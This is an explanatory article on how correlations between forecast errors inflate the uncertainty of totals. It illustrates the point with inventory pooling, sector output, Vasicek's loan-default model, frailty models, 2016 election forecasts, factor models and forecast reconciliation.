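Suppose the thousand products are a thousand shades of paint. The company needs a separate buffer (safety stock) of each shade if it tints the paint at the factory, but only one buffer of white if it tints white paint to order. It wants enough paint to meet demand in 95% of weeks.

With separate stocks, each shade needs a buffer of 1.645 × 10 = 16.45 tins, or 16,450 in all. The single buffer of white paint should be 1.645 × 1,048 = 1,724 tins. A manager who assumes that the shades are independent will calculate a buffer of 1.645 × 316 = 520 tins. That is enough in only 69% of weeks, so the company will run out about six times as often as planned.

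Suppose each leftover tin costs $1 and each missed sale costs $19. Then it is best to have enough paint in exactly 95% of weeks.

| Buffer of white paint | How the manager arrived at it | Weeks with enough paint | Average shortage per week | Average cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 tins | Assumed independence | 69% | 209 tins | $4,690 |
| 1,724 tins | Included the correlation | 95% | 22 tins | $2,160 |
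| 16,450 tins | Added up the single buffers | 100% | 0 tins | $16,450 |

The manager who assumes independence expects an average shortage of 7 tins a week and a cost of about $650. Adding up the single buffers costs even more here, but which mistake is worse depends on the cost of a shortage. If a missed sale cost $999, as it might for a vital medicine, the company should aim to meet demand in 99.9% of weeks. Assuming independence would then cost about $100,000 a week, compared with $31,000 for adding up the single buffers.

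Pooling normally reduces the stock a company needs, but slow sellers can be an exception. If each shade has a 4% chance of selling one tin in a week, a company that stocks none still meets all the demand for any given shade in 96% of weeks. A pooled stock would need about 50 tins to meet all demand in 95% of weeks. *A Copula Approach to Inventory Pooling Problems with Newsvendor Products* (2012) reviews several studies in which pooling raises the best stock level, including one of lopsided demand where this is called an "inventory anomaly".

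### Eppen's square-root rule

Eppen's 1979 paper, the classic analysis of pooling stock across locations, assumes that demand at each location is normal, and that every location has the same cost per leftover unit and the same cost per missed sale. With the best stock level, the expected cost is then a constant times the standard deviation of demand. The constant is multiplied by the sum of the locations' standard deviations if each location holds its own stock, and by the standard deviation of total demand if the stock is pooled.

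Pooling therefore never raises the expected cost under these assumptions. If N locations have identical and uncorrelated demand, separate stocks cost N times as much as one location, while a pooled stock costs √N times as much. If every pair of locations has a correlation of r, then

pooled cost / separate cost = √([1 + (N − 1)r] / N)

This equals 1/√M, where M is the effective number of series. The table shows the percentage of the cost that pooling saves.

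| Correlation | 2 locations | 10 locations | 100 locations | 1,000 locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 68% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 67% | 86% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 56% | 67% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 26% | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.01 barely weakens the case for pooling, but it can greatly increase the pooled stock a company needs. For the thousand shades of paint, it lowers the saving from 97% to 90%. A manager who assumes independence will still be right to pool, but will hold less than a third of the pooled stock the company needs.

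### Pooling in real demand data

Alfaro and Corbett (2003), in *The value of SKU rationalization in practice*, tested pooling on two years of weekly demand at a chemical manufacturer. The company sold plastic to automotive suppliers in rolls of many widths, and stocked each width as a separate product variant, or stock-keeping unit (SKU). It could instead stock wide rolls and cut them to order. For three grades of plastic, they simulated the costs of both approaches, using the best stock levels for each.

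They found correlations of −0.1 to 0.1 between widths and called them negligible. But the table above suggests that a correlation of 0.1 between every pair would reduce the saving considerably. The middle columns below show what Eppen's formula predicts after allowing for some widths varying much more than others.

| Grade | Widths | Predicted saving, correlation 0 | Predicted saving, correlation 0.1 | Simulated saving |
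|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 35 | 74% | 60% | 78% |
| S2 | 80 | 79% | 62% | 73% |
| S2/P | 34 | 72% | 59% | 49% |

Pooling produces savings for all three grades, but S2/P saves much less than S1 despite having almost the same number of widths. Alfaro and Corbett attribute this to fewer widths accounting for most of the variation in S2/P. According to the formula, that difference should reduce the saving by only about two percentage points. Small positive correlations could explain part of the remaining gap, though even an average correlation of 0.1 would leave the predicted saving ten points too high. The formula also assumes normal demand, and this company's demand was so erratic that no standard distribution fitted it well. The variance ratio of each grade's weekly demand would have shown directly how much the correlations mattered.

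Extreme demand is another possible reason for the gap, because it weakens pooling even when the locations are independent. In *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, Bimpikis and Markakis study distributions in which huge sales are far more likely than under a normal curve. With 50 independent locations and normal demand, separate stocks cost 7.1 times as much as a pooled one. The ratio falls to 2.5 in their simulations with a heavy-tailed distribution (a power law with an exponent of 1.5). They show that such a distribution fits a year's sales of 626 similar sneakers at a North American retailer far better than a normal one. The data show how sales differ from one shoe to another, so they are most relevant to a new product with no sales history.

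Çömez-Dolgan and Tanyeri (2015), in *Inventory performance with pooling*, studied 270 mergers between American firms in the same industry from 1981 to 2009. After merging, the firms sold their stock faster relative to their industry, and the improvement was especially large where the two firms' demands had been negatively correlated. Mergers change much besides stock, so the general improvement could have other causes. The link with correlation is harder to explain in other ways, and Eppen's formula predicts it.

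### When ignoring the correlation costs nothing

A company that makes a separate decision for each product can ignore the correlation. If the paint company tints at the factory, the right buffer for each shade is 16.45 tins whatever the other shades do. The expected cost of all thousand separate stocks, about $20,600 a week at the prices above, doesn't depend on the correlation either. The number of shades that run out doesn't vary much with f. It averages about 50 a week, with 73 when f is +2 and 32 when f is −2. The correlation does matter once the shades share something limited, such as a truck, a warehouse or a credit line.

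The correlation also doesn't matter to someone who needs only the expected total. If a carrier charges a flat $1 a tin, the expected bill is $50,000 with or without the correlation. But if the carrier adds a surcharge in weeks when the company ships more than 51,000 tins, the expected bill depends on the spread, because the spread affects the chance of paying the surcharge. That chance is 17%, but a manager who assumes independence would put it at less than 0.1%.

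With few series and weak correlation, the error is too small to matter. If (N − 1) × r is below 0.1, the variance ratio is below 1.1, and an interval meant to cover 95% of outcomes still covers about 94%. Ten products with a correlation of 0.01 meet this condition, but a thousand products would need an average correlation below 0.0001.

A company with a record of its past totals doesn't need to measure the correlations, because the errors of those totals already include every covariance. One year of weekly errors gives their standard deviation to within about 10%, which is easily enough to tell 316 from 1,048. The record is less useful if the product range has changed a lot, or if the company needs the uncertainty of a total it has never tracked, such as sales of a new group of products.

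## Evidence from growth forecasts, industrial output, defaults and elections

Nobody records the common factor f, so researchers have to infer it from series that move together. But series can also move together because trouble in one spreads to the others, or because the analyst left out an available variable. Researchers studying economic growth, industrial output and loan defaults have to separate these explanations. Elections pose a different problem because each one shows only a single value of f.

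### Growth forecasts

Forecasts of economic growth are too optimistic on average. In the IMF working paper *Forecast Errors and Uncertainty Shocks*, Nowak and Chatterjee (2016) trace this optimism to common factors in different countries' forecast errors. These factors are related to general uncertainty about American economic and financial prospects and to global demand, and they matter most for advanced economies and the G20.

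Forecasters could subtract this optimism if it were constant, but it is harder to remove because it rises and falls with uncertainty. It also affects many countries in the same year. If common factors explained even a quarter of the error variance for each of 50 equally large countries, and pushed all the errors in the same direction, the standard deviation of the error in their average growth would be 3.6 times as large as if the errors were independent.

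Nowak and Chatterjee also find that growth tends to be lower in the year after this kind of overoptimism increases. They conclude that forecasters could improve their next forecasts by using the shared structure of their past errors.

Shared forecast errors look difficult to predict in the United States. In *Financial Variables and Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, Barnes and Olivei studied year-ahead forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation by the Federal Reserve's staff and two panels of private forecasters. The errors share a common factor, but a large set of financial variables has only limited power to predict it, though some variables matter in particular periods. This result doesn't contradict the multi-country study, because it covers only three variables in one country. Still, it is easier to link past errors to uncertainty than to predict the direction of next year's errors.

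Countries also trade with and lend to each other, so a recession in one can cause recessions elsewhere without any global shock. Abate (2019), in *Adding Space to the International Business Cycle*, allowed for both global shocks and these spillovers in annual growth data for 117 countries from 1970 to 2016, and attributes the dependence between countries to both. Researchers studying American industry could measure how much each contributes, because the government publishes tables of what industries buy from one another.

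### The output of 117 industries

Foerster, Sarte and Watson (2011), in *Sectoral versus Aggregate Shocks*, split the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production, which covers manufacturing, mining and utilities, into 117 sectors, such as cement, breweries and motor vehicle parts. They calculated quarterly growth at annual rates from 1972 to 2007. These are growth rates rather than forecast errors, but their variance is the same as the error variance from forecasting average growth every quarter, so the arithmetic is the same.

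Total growth had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, which fell to 1.9 when Foerster and colleagues set all the covariances between sectors to zero. The variance ratio is therefore about 10, close to the 10.99 of the thousand-product example, although this data has only 117 series, with an average correlation of 0.19.

| | 1972–1983 | 1984–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two sectors | 0.27 | 0.11 |
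| Standard deviation of total growth | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| The same, without covariances | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Variance ratio | 13 | 5 |
| Share of the total's variance from two common factors | 89% | 87% |
| Share of the median sector's variance from those factors | 41% | 19% |

After 1984, the factors explained only a fifth of the variance of a typical sector but still nearly all the variance of the total.

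The sectors differ widely in volatility, which reduces the effect of their correlation. Before 1984, the standard deviation of growth was 132 points for iron ore mining and 4.3 for bakeries. For 117 equally weighted sectors with an average correlation of 0.19, the equal-correlation formula, which assumes equal variances, would give a variance ratio of 23. The actual ratio is about 15.

Differences in sector size matter much less. When Foerster and colleagues gave every sector the same weight, the standard deviation of total growth rose from 5.8 to 6.9 points. Large sectors therefore can't be the main reason the total is so volatile, even though the four largest make up 20% of industrial production. The test doesn't measure the effect of large firms, since one firm's troubles may affect several sectors or only part of one.

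The sectors that best track total growth need not be large. Foerster and colleagues ranked sectors by how much of their variance came from the factors. Before 1984, the top five all made metal products or machinery, and together they accounted for 83% of the variation in total growth. After 1984, a different top five, including plastic products and household furniture and kitchen cabinets, accounted for 74%. Electric power, the largest sector, was in neither group.

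### Links that look like a shared shock

When a steel mill stops work, the disruption to other sectors can look like a shared shock in a factor model. Foerster and colleagues therefore built an economic model of the 117 sectors in which each buys materials and capital goods from the others, with purchase shares taken from official tables for 1997. They ran the model backwards to infer each sector's productivity shocks from the observed growth rates, which removed the effect of the links between sectors. They then fitted a factor model to these shocks.

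When links between sectors are taken into account, shared shocks explain 81% of the variance of total growth in 1972–1983 and 50% in 1984–2007. When the links are ignored, the figures are 89% and 87%. So in the later period, more than a third of the variance that had been attributed to a common factor came from shocks to single sectors that spread to others.

The links between sectors can't produce the observed correlations alone. When Foerster and colleagues simulated the model with unrelated shocks to each sector, the average correlation between sectors was 0.05 in the earlier period and 0.04 in the later one, compared with 0.27 and 0.11 in the data. The factor share fell because, by the model's estimates, the variance due to shared shocks fell by almost 90% between the two periods, while the variance due to sector-specific shocks roughly halved.

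Splitting industry into more sectors lowers the average correlation between them but barely changes the estimated contribution of shared shocks to variation in the total. After 1984, the average correlation is 0.22 with 26 broad sectors and 0.11 with 117. The estimated contribution of shared shocks is 53% with 26 sectors and 50% with 117.

The 50% estimate for the sector-specific share after 1984 depends on the economic model, which is the weakest part of the study. If each sector makes its own capital goods, so that shocks can spread only through materials, the estimate is 69%. In their 2008 draft, Foerster and colleagues put it at 30%. Official tables also leave out most maintenance work, so the researchers made what they call a "rough-and-ready" adjustment, adding 25% of reported investment to each sector's purchases from itself. Adding 35% gave much the same results, but with 15% they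 could no longer recover the shocks. Shocks that look shared within industry may also have begun in a single sector outside it, such as finance or farming.

None of this affects the variance ratio, which comes directly from the data. But the origin of the covariances matters for predicting the total, because a shock that starts in steel gives some warning before it reaches the steel users.

### Vasicek's model of a loan portfolio

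Loans are a harder case than products or industries, because each one either defaults or doesn't. In 1987 Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician at the credit-risk company KMV, worked out how a single common factor affects the number of defaults in a large portfolio.

Suppose the financial condition of borrower i at the end of the year is

Aᵢ = √r × f + √(1 − r) × eᵢ

where f is the state of the economy and eᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. The variance of Aᵢ is then r + (1 − r) = 1, and the correlation between the conditions of any two borrowers is r.

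A borrower defaults if Aᵢ falls below a threshold c. If the probability of default is 1%, c is −2.326, because a standard normal variable falls below that value 1% of the time.

Now suppose that the lender knows f. Borrower i defaults if

eᵢ < (c − √r × f) / √(1 − r)

and the probability of this is

p(f) = Φ[(c − √r × f) / √(1 − r)]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal quantity falls below x. Once f is given, only the eᵢ are left, and they are independent. In a very large portfolio their effects cancel, so the share of loans that default is almost exactly p(f). All the remaining uncertainty about the portfolio comes from f.

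With a default probability of 1% and r = 0.2, the formula gives these default rates:

| State of the economy, f | Years at least this bad | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 in 6 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.5% |
| −1 | 1 in 6 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 1 in 44 | 5.5% |
| −3.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 14.6% |

The last row is the 99.9th percentile of the default rate. Setting f = −3.09 in the formula gives (−2.326 + 0.447 × 3.09) / 0.894 = −1.056, and Φ(−1.056) is 14.6%. For a portfolio of 1,000 independent loans, the 99.9th percentile would be 21 defaults, or about 2%. A bank that loses the full value of each defaulted loan and wants to survive all but the worst year in a thousand therefore needs about seven times as much capital as it would if the loans were independent.

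The correlation r is between the borrowers' finances, and their defaults are much less correlated. The chance that two borrowers both default is 0.034%, compared with 0.01% if they were independent, so the correlation between their defaults is only 0.024. But with 1,000 loans, the variance ratio is 1 + 999 × 0.024, or about 25, and the effective number of loans is 40.

The variance alone doesn't describe the distribution of default rates. The default rate of a very large portfolio has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A normal curve with that spread would put the 99.9th percentile at 5.8%, well under half the true figure. In most years defaults are below average, and the occasional very bad year makes up the difference, so the multipliers for normal intervals don't work.

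The result also depends on r, which a bank has to estimate from a limited number of recessions. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) cites estimates of 14.4% for firms in different sectors and 19.7% for firms in the same sector. With these values, the formula gives 99.9th percentiles of 10.6% and 14.3%.

### Defaults that cluster more than expected

Some banks set their capital with models like Vasicek's, in which common risk factors account for all the correlation between defaults. Das and colleagues tested whether observable factors are enough to explain this correlation. They used data on 2,770 American non-financial companies from January 1979 to October 2004, of which 495 defaulted.

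An earlier model calculated each company's expected default rate for each month from four variables: the company's distance to default (how far its assets exceed its debts, measured in standard deviations), its share price return over the past year, the three-month Treasury bill rate and the past year's return on the S&P 500. The last two are the same for every company. The first two differ between companies but tend to worsen together in a recession.

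If these variables capture all the dependence, then defaults are independent once the variables are known. Das and colleagues tested this by dividing the 26 years into windows of unequal length, so that the expected number of defaults across all the companies was the same in each. A window might last many months in a boom but only a few weeks in a recession. If defaults are independent in this way, the number per window should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean.

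| Expected defaults per window | Number of windows | Variance if independent | Actual variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2.04 | 2.92 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 116 | 4.04 | 5.83 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 77 | 6.04 | 10.37 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 58 | 8.04 | 14.93 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 46 | 10.03 | 20.07 | 2.0 |

The last column shows the variance ratio of the defaults, which grows with window size, as one would expect if an unobserved factor stays high or low for a long time. Das and colleagues rejected independence at every window size, and the chance of so much variation under independence was below 1 in 1,000 each time. In windows of four or more expected defaults, unusually bad windows also tended to follow other bad ones.

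The observed variables still account for most of the clustering of defaults. Measured in calendar time, the gaps between successive defaults have a variance of 4.15 (after rescaling to the same average), compared with 0.89 if defaults arrived independently at a constant rate. Measuring time in expected defaults reduces the variance to 1.17, which removes about 90% of the excess.

Das and colleagues calculated that an extra correlation between companies of 0.01 to 0.04 would reproduce the worst 25% of the windows. Even 0.04, though far below Vasicek's 0.2, has a large effect on extreme outcomes. At a default probability of 1%, Vasicek's formula puts the 99.9th percentile of a very large portfolio's default rate at 4.1% with a correlation of 0.04, compared with 1% with no correlation.

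Das and colleagues acknowledge that the test can fail either because defaults depend on one another even after accounting for everything relevant, or because the four variables are an incomplete list. They found some support for the second reason, since more companies defaulted than the model predicted when American industrial production had been growing slowly. Adding industrial production improved the model but left the excess clustering almost as strong, with one summary statistic, which should be near zero under independence, falling only from 3.48 to 3.25 standard deviations.

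A reply, *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, modifies the tests and disputes the conclusion. The result is unsurprisingly sensitive to the test used, since the excess correlation is small and the record contains only 46 windows, each with ten expected defaults.

### Adding the missing factor

Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, put an unobserved factor into the model and estimated it from the defaults. Frailty is the statistical term for an unobserved influence on the chance of an event. Their data are nearly the same as those of Das and colleagues, with 2,793 companies and 496 defaults. The expected default rate of a company is now

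exp(observed variables + Y + Z)

where each observed variable has its own coefficient, Z is a constant specific to the company, and Y is the hidden factor, the same for all companies in a given month. Y drifts randomly and tends to return to its average, with half of any shock fading in about three years.

The estimate of Y rises when more companies default than the observed variables imply and falls when fewer do. Defaults stayed above expectations from 1986 to 1991 and below them in the mid-1990s. For the same observed variables, Y made every company about three times as likely to default in 2001 as in 1995. An analyst looking at a single company could hardly have noticed this, because most companies never default.

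Duffie and colleagues then calculated the distribution of how many of the 1,813 companies active in their data at the start of 1998 would default over the next five years. The 95th percentile was 216 defaults and the 99th was 265. The actual number was 195, at about the 91st percentile, so 1998–2002 was a bad period but not an extraordinary one. In the model without the hidden factor, the probability of 195 or more defaults would have been almost zero. On their test portfolios, conventional estimates of extreme losses were too low by a factor of about ten.

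The hidden factor widens the distribution in two ways, which were about equally important. Y may rise or fall over the five years, and this affects all the companies at once. The starting level of Y is also unknown, and if it is higher than the lender thinks, the lender's estimate of every default probability in the portfolio is too low from the first day. The error in estimated mean demand has the same effect in the safety-stock calculations of Prak and colleagues, where it is common to every period.

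The 1998 calculation is a weaker test than it seems, because its coefficients came from the full record, including the defaults of 1998 to 2002. Duffie and colleagues also found that even 25 years of default data were not enough to estimate precisely how Y behaves over time. When they allowed for this uncertainty, the estimated probability of extreme losses rose further.

Y may also reflect contagion between companies rather than a shared influence. The failure of the Penn Central railway in 1970 hurt companies that depended on it, and the bankruptcy of the parts maker Delphi in 2005 threatened General Motors. The model leaves out contagion, so a chain of linked failures would appear as a rise in Y, much as a steel strike can appear in a factor model as a shock to all of industry. As a partial check, Duffie and colleagues added the recent average default rate to the observed variables. The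 rate was statistically significant, but the hidden factor still had an important role in the extreme losses.

They argue that lenders should allow for missing factors because they can't list them all in advance, citing American subprime mortgages as an example. Most models of mortgage losses left out how well brokers had documented borrowers' finances. The documentation turned out to be worse than assumed for many borrowers at once, and financial institutions reported losses of about $800 billion. Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, simulated the hidden-factor model to study collateralized debt obligations, securities that pool many loans and sell the losses in layers. The safest layers lose money only if many loans default together, so their price depends heavily on the correlation between defaults. Luo, Tang and Wang attribute part of the mispricing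 of these securities before the crisis to misspecified models and part to short records of past defaults.

### The 2016 presidential election

An American presidential election is a weighted total too. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins it, and the candidate with a majority of electoral votes becomes president. In 2016, several organisations used largely the same state polls to estimate the odds that Hillary Clinton would beat Donald Trump, but their final estimates differed widely.

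| Forecaster | Clinton | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* | 85% | 15% |
| *HuffPost* | 98% | 2% |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 1% |

Trump won, taking Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by less than one percentage point each. Clinton would have become president had she won those three.

Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight put Hillary Clinton's chances in 2016 at 84% in Wisconsin, 79% in Michigan and 77% in Pennsylvania. Calculating the chance that she would lose all three also requires knowing how the polling errors are correlated. Vasicek's formula for loan defaults applies here, with states in place of loans.

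| Correlation between the states' polling errors | Chance that Clinton loses all three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 9% |
| 1 | 16% |

The odds in each state are the same in every row.

FiveThirtyEight simulated errors that affected the whole country, errors shared by states similar in region and population, and errors specific to each state. When the simulated polls overstated Clinton's support in Wisconsin, they usually overstated it in Michigan too.

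The Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, combined the state odds as if they were independent and then allowed for a shift that affected all states equally. Wang gave this common factor a very small standard deviation. After the election, he wrote that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five.

Suppose a candidate loses only if the polls err in her favour by at least 2 points in every state at once. If this shared error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, she has a 99.4% chance of winning. If the standard deviation is 4 points, her chance is 69%. More state polls would hardly change either figure.

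Correlation was only one reason the odds differed. FiveThirtyEight also gave very large errors a higher probability than a normal distribution does and treated the many undecided voters as a source of extra uncertainty.

One election is also weak evidence about the size of the shared error. Trump's victory was 29 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's 29% forecast as under a 1% forecast, which counts heavily against the 1%. But it can't show whether 29% was a better forecast than 15% or 40%. The fifty states shared one national polling error, so their results don't provide fifty tests of its size. Forecasters have to estimate it from past elections, few of which had good polls in most states.

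## Factor models: estimating the shared part

A retailer that forecasts every week collects far more past errors than an election forecaster, but it can still miss the shared part if it compares products two at a time. Suppose the retailer with a thousand products has 100 weeks of forecast errors and calculates the correlation for each of its 499,500 pairs. Each estimate is far too noisy to reveal the true correlation of 0.01. If the products' errors were independent, about 25,000 pairs would look correlated by chance at the usual 95% level. With f present, about 25,500 would, an excess that is easy to overlook.

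The shared part is obvious in the total. A variance estimated from 100 weeks has a standard error of about 14%, so the retailer will find a variance ratio of roughly 11, give or take 1.6. If the products were independent, the ratio would be 1, give or take 0.14. The variance ratio depends on the average correlation across all pairs, so most of the noise in the individual correlation estimates cancels.

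But a variance ratio describes only one total. If rainy-day and sunny-day products offset each other, the ratio for the whole company can be close to 1 while the ratio for the rainy-day products alone is 6. To calculate the uncertainty of any total, including one it has never tracked, the retailer needs the whole covariance matrix.

### Half a million numbers or two thousand

The covariance matrix of 1,000 products contains 1,000 variances and 499,500 covariances, or 500,500 numbers in all. The retailer has only 100,000 data points to estimate them from. Because there are more products than weeks, some weighted sum of the products' errors is always exactly zero in every past week. A covariance matrix calculated directly from the data will show such sums as free of risk, even though they are not.

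A factor model avoids this by assuming that a few common factors produce all the covariances:

Covariance matrix = BΣB′ + D

B is a table of loadings with one row per series and one column per factor, and B′ is B with its rows and columns swapped. Σ is the covariance matrix of the factors. D has the specific variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. With a single factor, the covariance of series i and j is bᵢ × bⱼ × Var(f), and the variance of series i is bᵢ² × Var(f) + Var(eᵢ).

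Doubling every loading and halving f would describe the same errors, so forecasters usually fix the variance of f at 1. That leaves 1,000 loadings and 1,000 specific variances, or 2,000 numbers instead of 500,500. With 12 factors, the model needs about 13,000. The saving grows with the number of series. Hollyman and colleagues wrote in a 2024 paper that the full matrix for 100,000 series needs 40 gigabytes of memory. A one-factor model of the same series would fit in less than one megabyte.

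The loading estimates for individual products can still be very poor. Even if the retailer knew f for all 100 weeks, it would estimate each product's loading as 1, give or take 1, and about one product in six would appear to have a negative loading. But the estimated loadings would add up to 1,000, give or take only about 31. That sum determines how exposed the total is to f, so the model can still describe the total well.

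### Errors, not sales

The retailer should fit the model to its forecast errors rather than its sales, because expected growth isn't a risk. Suppose sales of every product rose steadily from 50 to 60 units a week over the period, and the forecasts allowed for this. The products' sales would be correlated even if their forecast errors were independent. A factor model fitted to the sales would treat the growth as part of f and estimate the standard deviation of total sales at about 3,070 units instead of 1,048.

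The retailer's choice of errors also matters. Hollyman and colleagues object to the common practice of using errors from the data the forecasting models were fitted to. Complicated models often fit past data better than they forecast, so their errors on past data look too small.

Another common shortcut is to estimate the covariance matrix from one-period-ahead forecast errors and scale it up for longer horizons. If f is a random walk, as in the earlier example of a year's sales, a single product's error variance rises only from 100 in the first month to 111 in the twelfth. Scaling up the whole matrix by 11% gives a standard deviation of 1,104 units for the retailer's total sales in month 12. The true figure is 3,478, because f's part of the variance has grown twelvefold. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, a 2026 paper, calls estimating the matrix for longer horizons a significant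 challenge.

### Choosing the factors

The formula for the covariance matrix doesn't specify what the factors are. Hollyman and colleagues (2022) describe three ways to choose them: use observed variables, set the loadings in advance, or extract both factors and loadings from the data.

The factors can be observed variables, such as interest rates, inflation or a share index. The forecaster regresses each series' errors on these variables, and the coefficients are the loadings. Observed factors are easy to explain, but the list may be incomplete, as it was in the default models that left out a hidden factor. Suppose the retailer uses a weather index that has a correlation of 0.7 with f and assumes that the remaining errors are independent. Its estimate of the total's standard deviation will be 768 units, which is 27% too low.

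One of the series can also serve as the factor. West (2020), in *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series*, analysed monthly returns on 30 Vanguard mutual funds and searched for the patterns of dependence that led to the most profitable portfolios. In the best patterns, one fund, US Growth, was linked to many others. Given its return, the 12 index funds were almost independent of each other. West picked these patterns for their portfolios' returns over a test period, so they might not do as well later.

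An analyst can instead set the loadings in advance, for example by giving every Japanese share a loading of 1 on a "Japan" factor and every other share 0. A regression across all the shares then estimates the factors separately for each period. Hollyman and colleagues cite research on share returns in which loadings based on known characteristics can explain more of the variance than a purely statistical method, perhaps because they add information that the returns don't contain.

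Guha, Jang and Tambalotti (2025), in *Challenges in Achieving Explainability & Control with Supply Chain Forecasts*, describe a forecasting model of this kind that their team at Amazon has used since 2020. They usually set the loadings by hand to −1, 0 or 1. A clothing factor, for example, has a loading of 1 for every series related to clothing. Their factors represent shared trends in growth, so a surprise in one series changes the forecasts of all the series that share its factor. They demonstrate this with American inflation in early 2023, when surveyed professional forecasters expected core inflation to fall to about 3% within a year. Adding that expectation to the model also revised its forecast for clothing prices, which the survey doesn't cover.

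In the thousand-product example, every loading is 1, and the regression across products reduces to a plain average of that week's errors:

average error = f + (e₁ + … + e₁₀₀₀) / 1,000

Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, use the same special case to explain why factor estimates improve as series are added. The specific errors add a variance of s²/N to the average, where s² is the specific variance. Here s²/N is 0.099 and the variance of f is 1, so the squared correlation between the average and f is 1/1.099 = 0.91. The retailer can reconstruct past values of f to within about 0.3 without observing it.

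Treating the average as f counts the variances of the specific errors twice, because the average already contains all of those errors. The estimated variance of the total is then about 1,198,000 instead of 1,099,000, so the estimated standard deviation is 4% too high. With only 99 products, it would be 22% too high.

### Extracting factors from the data

Principal components analysis is the usual method when the forecaster has neither observed factors nor preset loadings. The first component is the weighted sum of the series that has the largest variance, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The second has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Series in different units need rescaling first, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate.

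If the retailer knew the true covariance matrix, the first component would weight all products equally and track f as well as the plain average does. With 100 weeks of data, the weights also pick up chance patterns. Standard results for large random matrices imply that this lowers the squared correlation with f from 0.91 to about 0.82, and that the method finds f only if the number of products times the number of weeks exceeds about 9,800. A retailer with 1,000 products therefore needs more than about 10 weeks, and one with 100 products needs more than about 98. Both are far fewer than the 38,000 weeks it takes to detect the correlation between two products.

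Adding more series doesn't always improve the estimate of f. Averaging 100 series with a specific variance of 99 each leaves an error variance of 0.99. Adding another 100 series with a specific variance of 400 each raises it to 1.25 if all series get equal weight. Adding copies of series already in the data doesn't reduce the error, because the copies have the same specific errors.

Boivin and Ng used 147 American economic series to forecast eight others. For 115 of the 147, the specific errors had correlations above 0.5 with those of other series. Factors extracted from as few as 40 selected series often forecast as well as or better than factors from all 147. Weighting the series by their quality also helped.

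### How many factors

The variances of the components, known as eigenvalues, help show how many factors there are. In the retailer's 100 weeks, the first would be about 2,190 and the second about 1,700. The second is close to the largest value that independent products would produce by chance, so the data support one factor. The first is about twice its true value of 1,099 because the method picks the weighted sum that happened to vary most, so the retailer shouldn't use it as an estimate of risk.

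When estimating the uncertainty of a broad total, it is safer to include too many factors than too few. A spurious factor has loadings of mixed sign that nearly cancel in the sum, so in this example it would change the total's variance by well under 1%, while leaving out f would remove 91% of that variance. If the total's past errors have a clearly larger variance than the model implies, a factor is probably missing.

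Hollyman and colleagues base the number of factors on the structure of the data. They forecast Australian domestic tourism with one factor for the whole country, seven for the states and four for purposes of travel (business, holidays, visiting friends and relatives, and other). Each series can respond only to the national factor and the factors for its own state and purpose. For example, business travel to Sydney has three loadings to estimate from the data instead of 12.

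### When the shared part changes

A factor's variance can change without visibly affecting single series. If the variance of f doubled, each product's variance would rise by 1%, but the total's standard deviation would rise by 38%, from 1,048 to 1,449 units. The average correlation between American industries fell by more than half after 1984, so changes of this size do happen.

Forecasters can follow such changes by giving recent data more weight, but this makes the estimates noisier. A variance estimated from 12 periods has a standard error of about 41%, compared with 14% for 100 periods. Hollyman and colleagues let the loadings drift and test three speeds. Information loses half its weight in 23 months at the fastest speed and in more than 11 years at the slowest. The choice of speed made little difference to the accuracy of their probability forecasts for tourism.

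West points out drawbacks of other methods. The standard model for a changing covariance matrix is quick to update, but it uses a single parameter for every cell, so it can't let some relationships change faster than others. Models with hidden factors that change over time are more flexible but require heavy simulation.

### Reconciling forecasts that don't add up

Companies often forecast a total and its parts separately, and the forecasts for the parts rarely add up to the forecast for the total. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the factor f next week equals 0.8 times its value this week plus a surprise. This week, total sales were 1,000 units above their average of 50,000. A forecast based on total sales gives 50,728 units for next week. If the retailer instead forecasts each product from that product's own sales, the forecasts add up to about 50,008, so the finance director's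 plan and the stock managers' plans differ by 720 units.

The most widely used remedy is minimum trace reconciliation, or MinT, which Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman published in 2019. It takes a separate forecast for every part and every total and adjusts them all so that they add up:

ỹ = S(S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹ŷ

Here ŷ is the list of original forecasts, ỹ is the list of reconciled forecasts, and S is a table of zeros and ones that records which parts belong to which totals. W is the covariance matrix of the original forecasts' errors, including the errors of the totals, and W⁻¹ is its inverse. Among all linear adjustments that make the forecasts add up without introducing bias, this one has the smallest sum of error variances. That sum is the trace of the reconciled forecasts' error covariance matrix, hence the name.

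With one total, the formula is simpler than it looks. Let d be the gap between the forecast of the total and the sum of the product forecasts. MinT adds a fraction gᵢ of the gap to the forecast of product i:

gᵢ = Cov(error of product i, d) / Var(d)

This is the coefficient from regressing the product's past errors on past gaps. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) derives the general version for many totals and concludes that MinT can change a forecast based only on such gaps.

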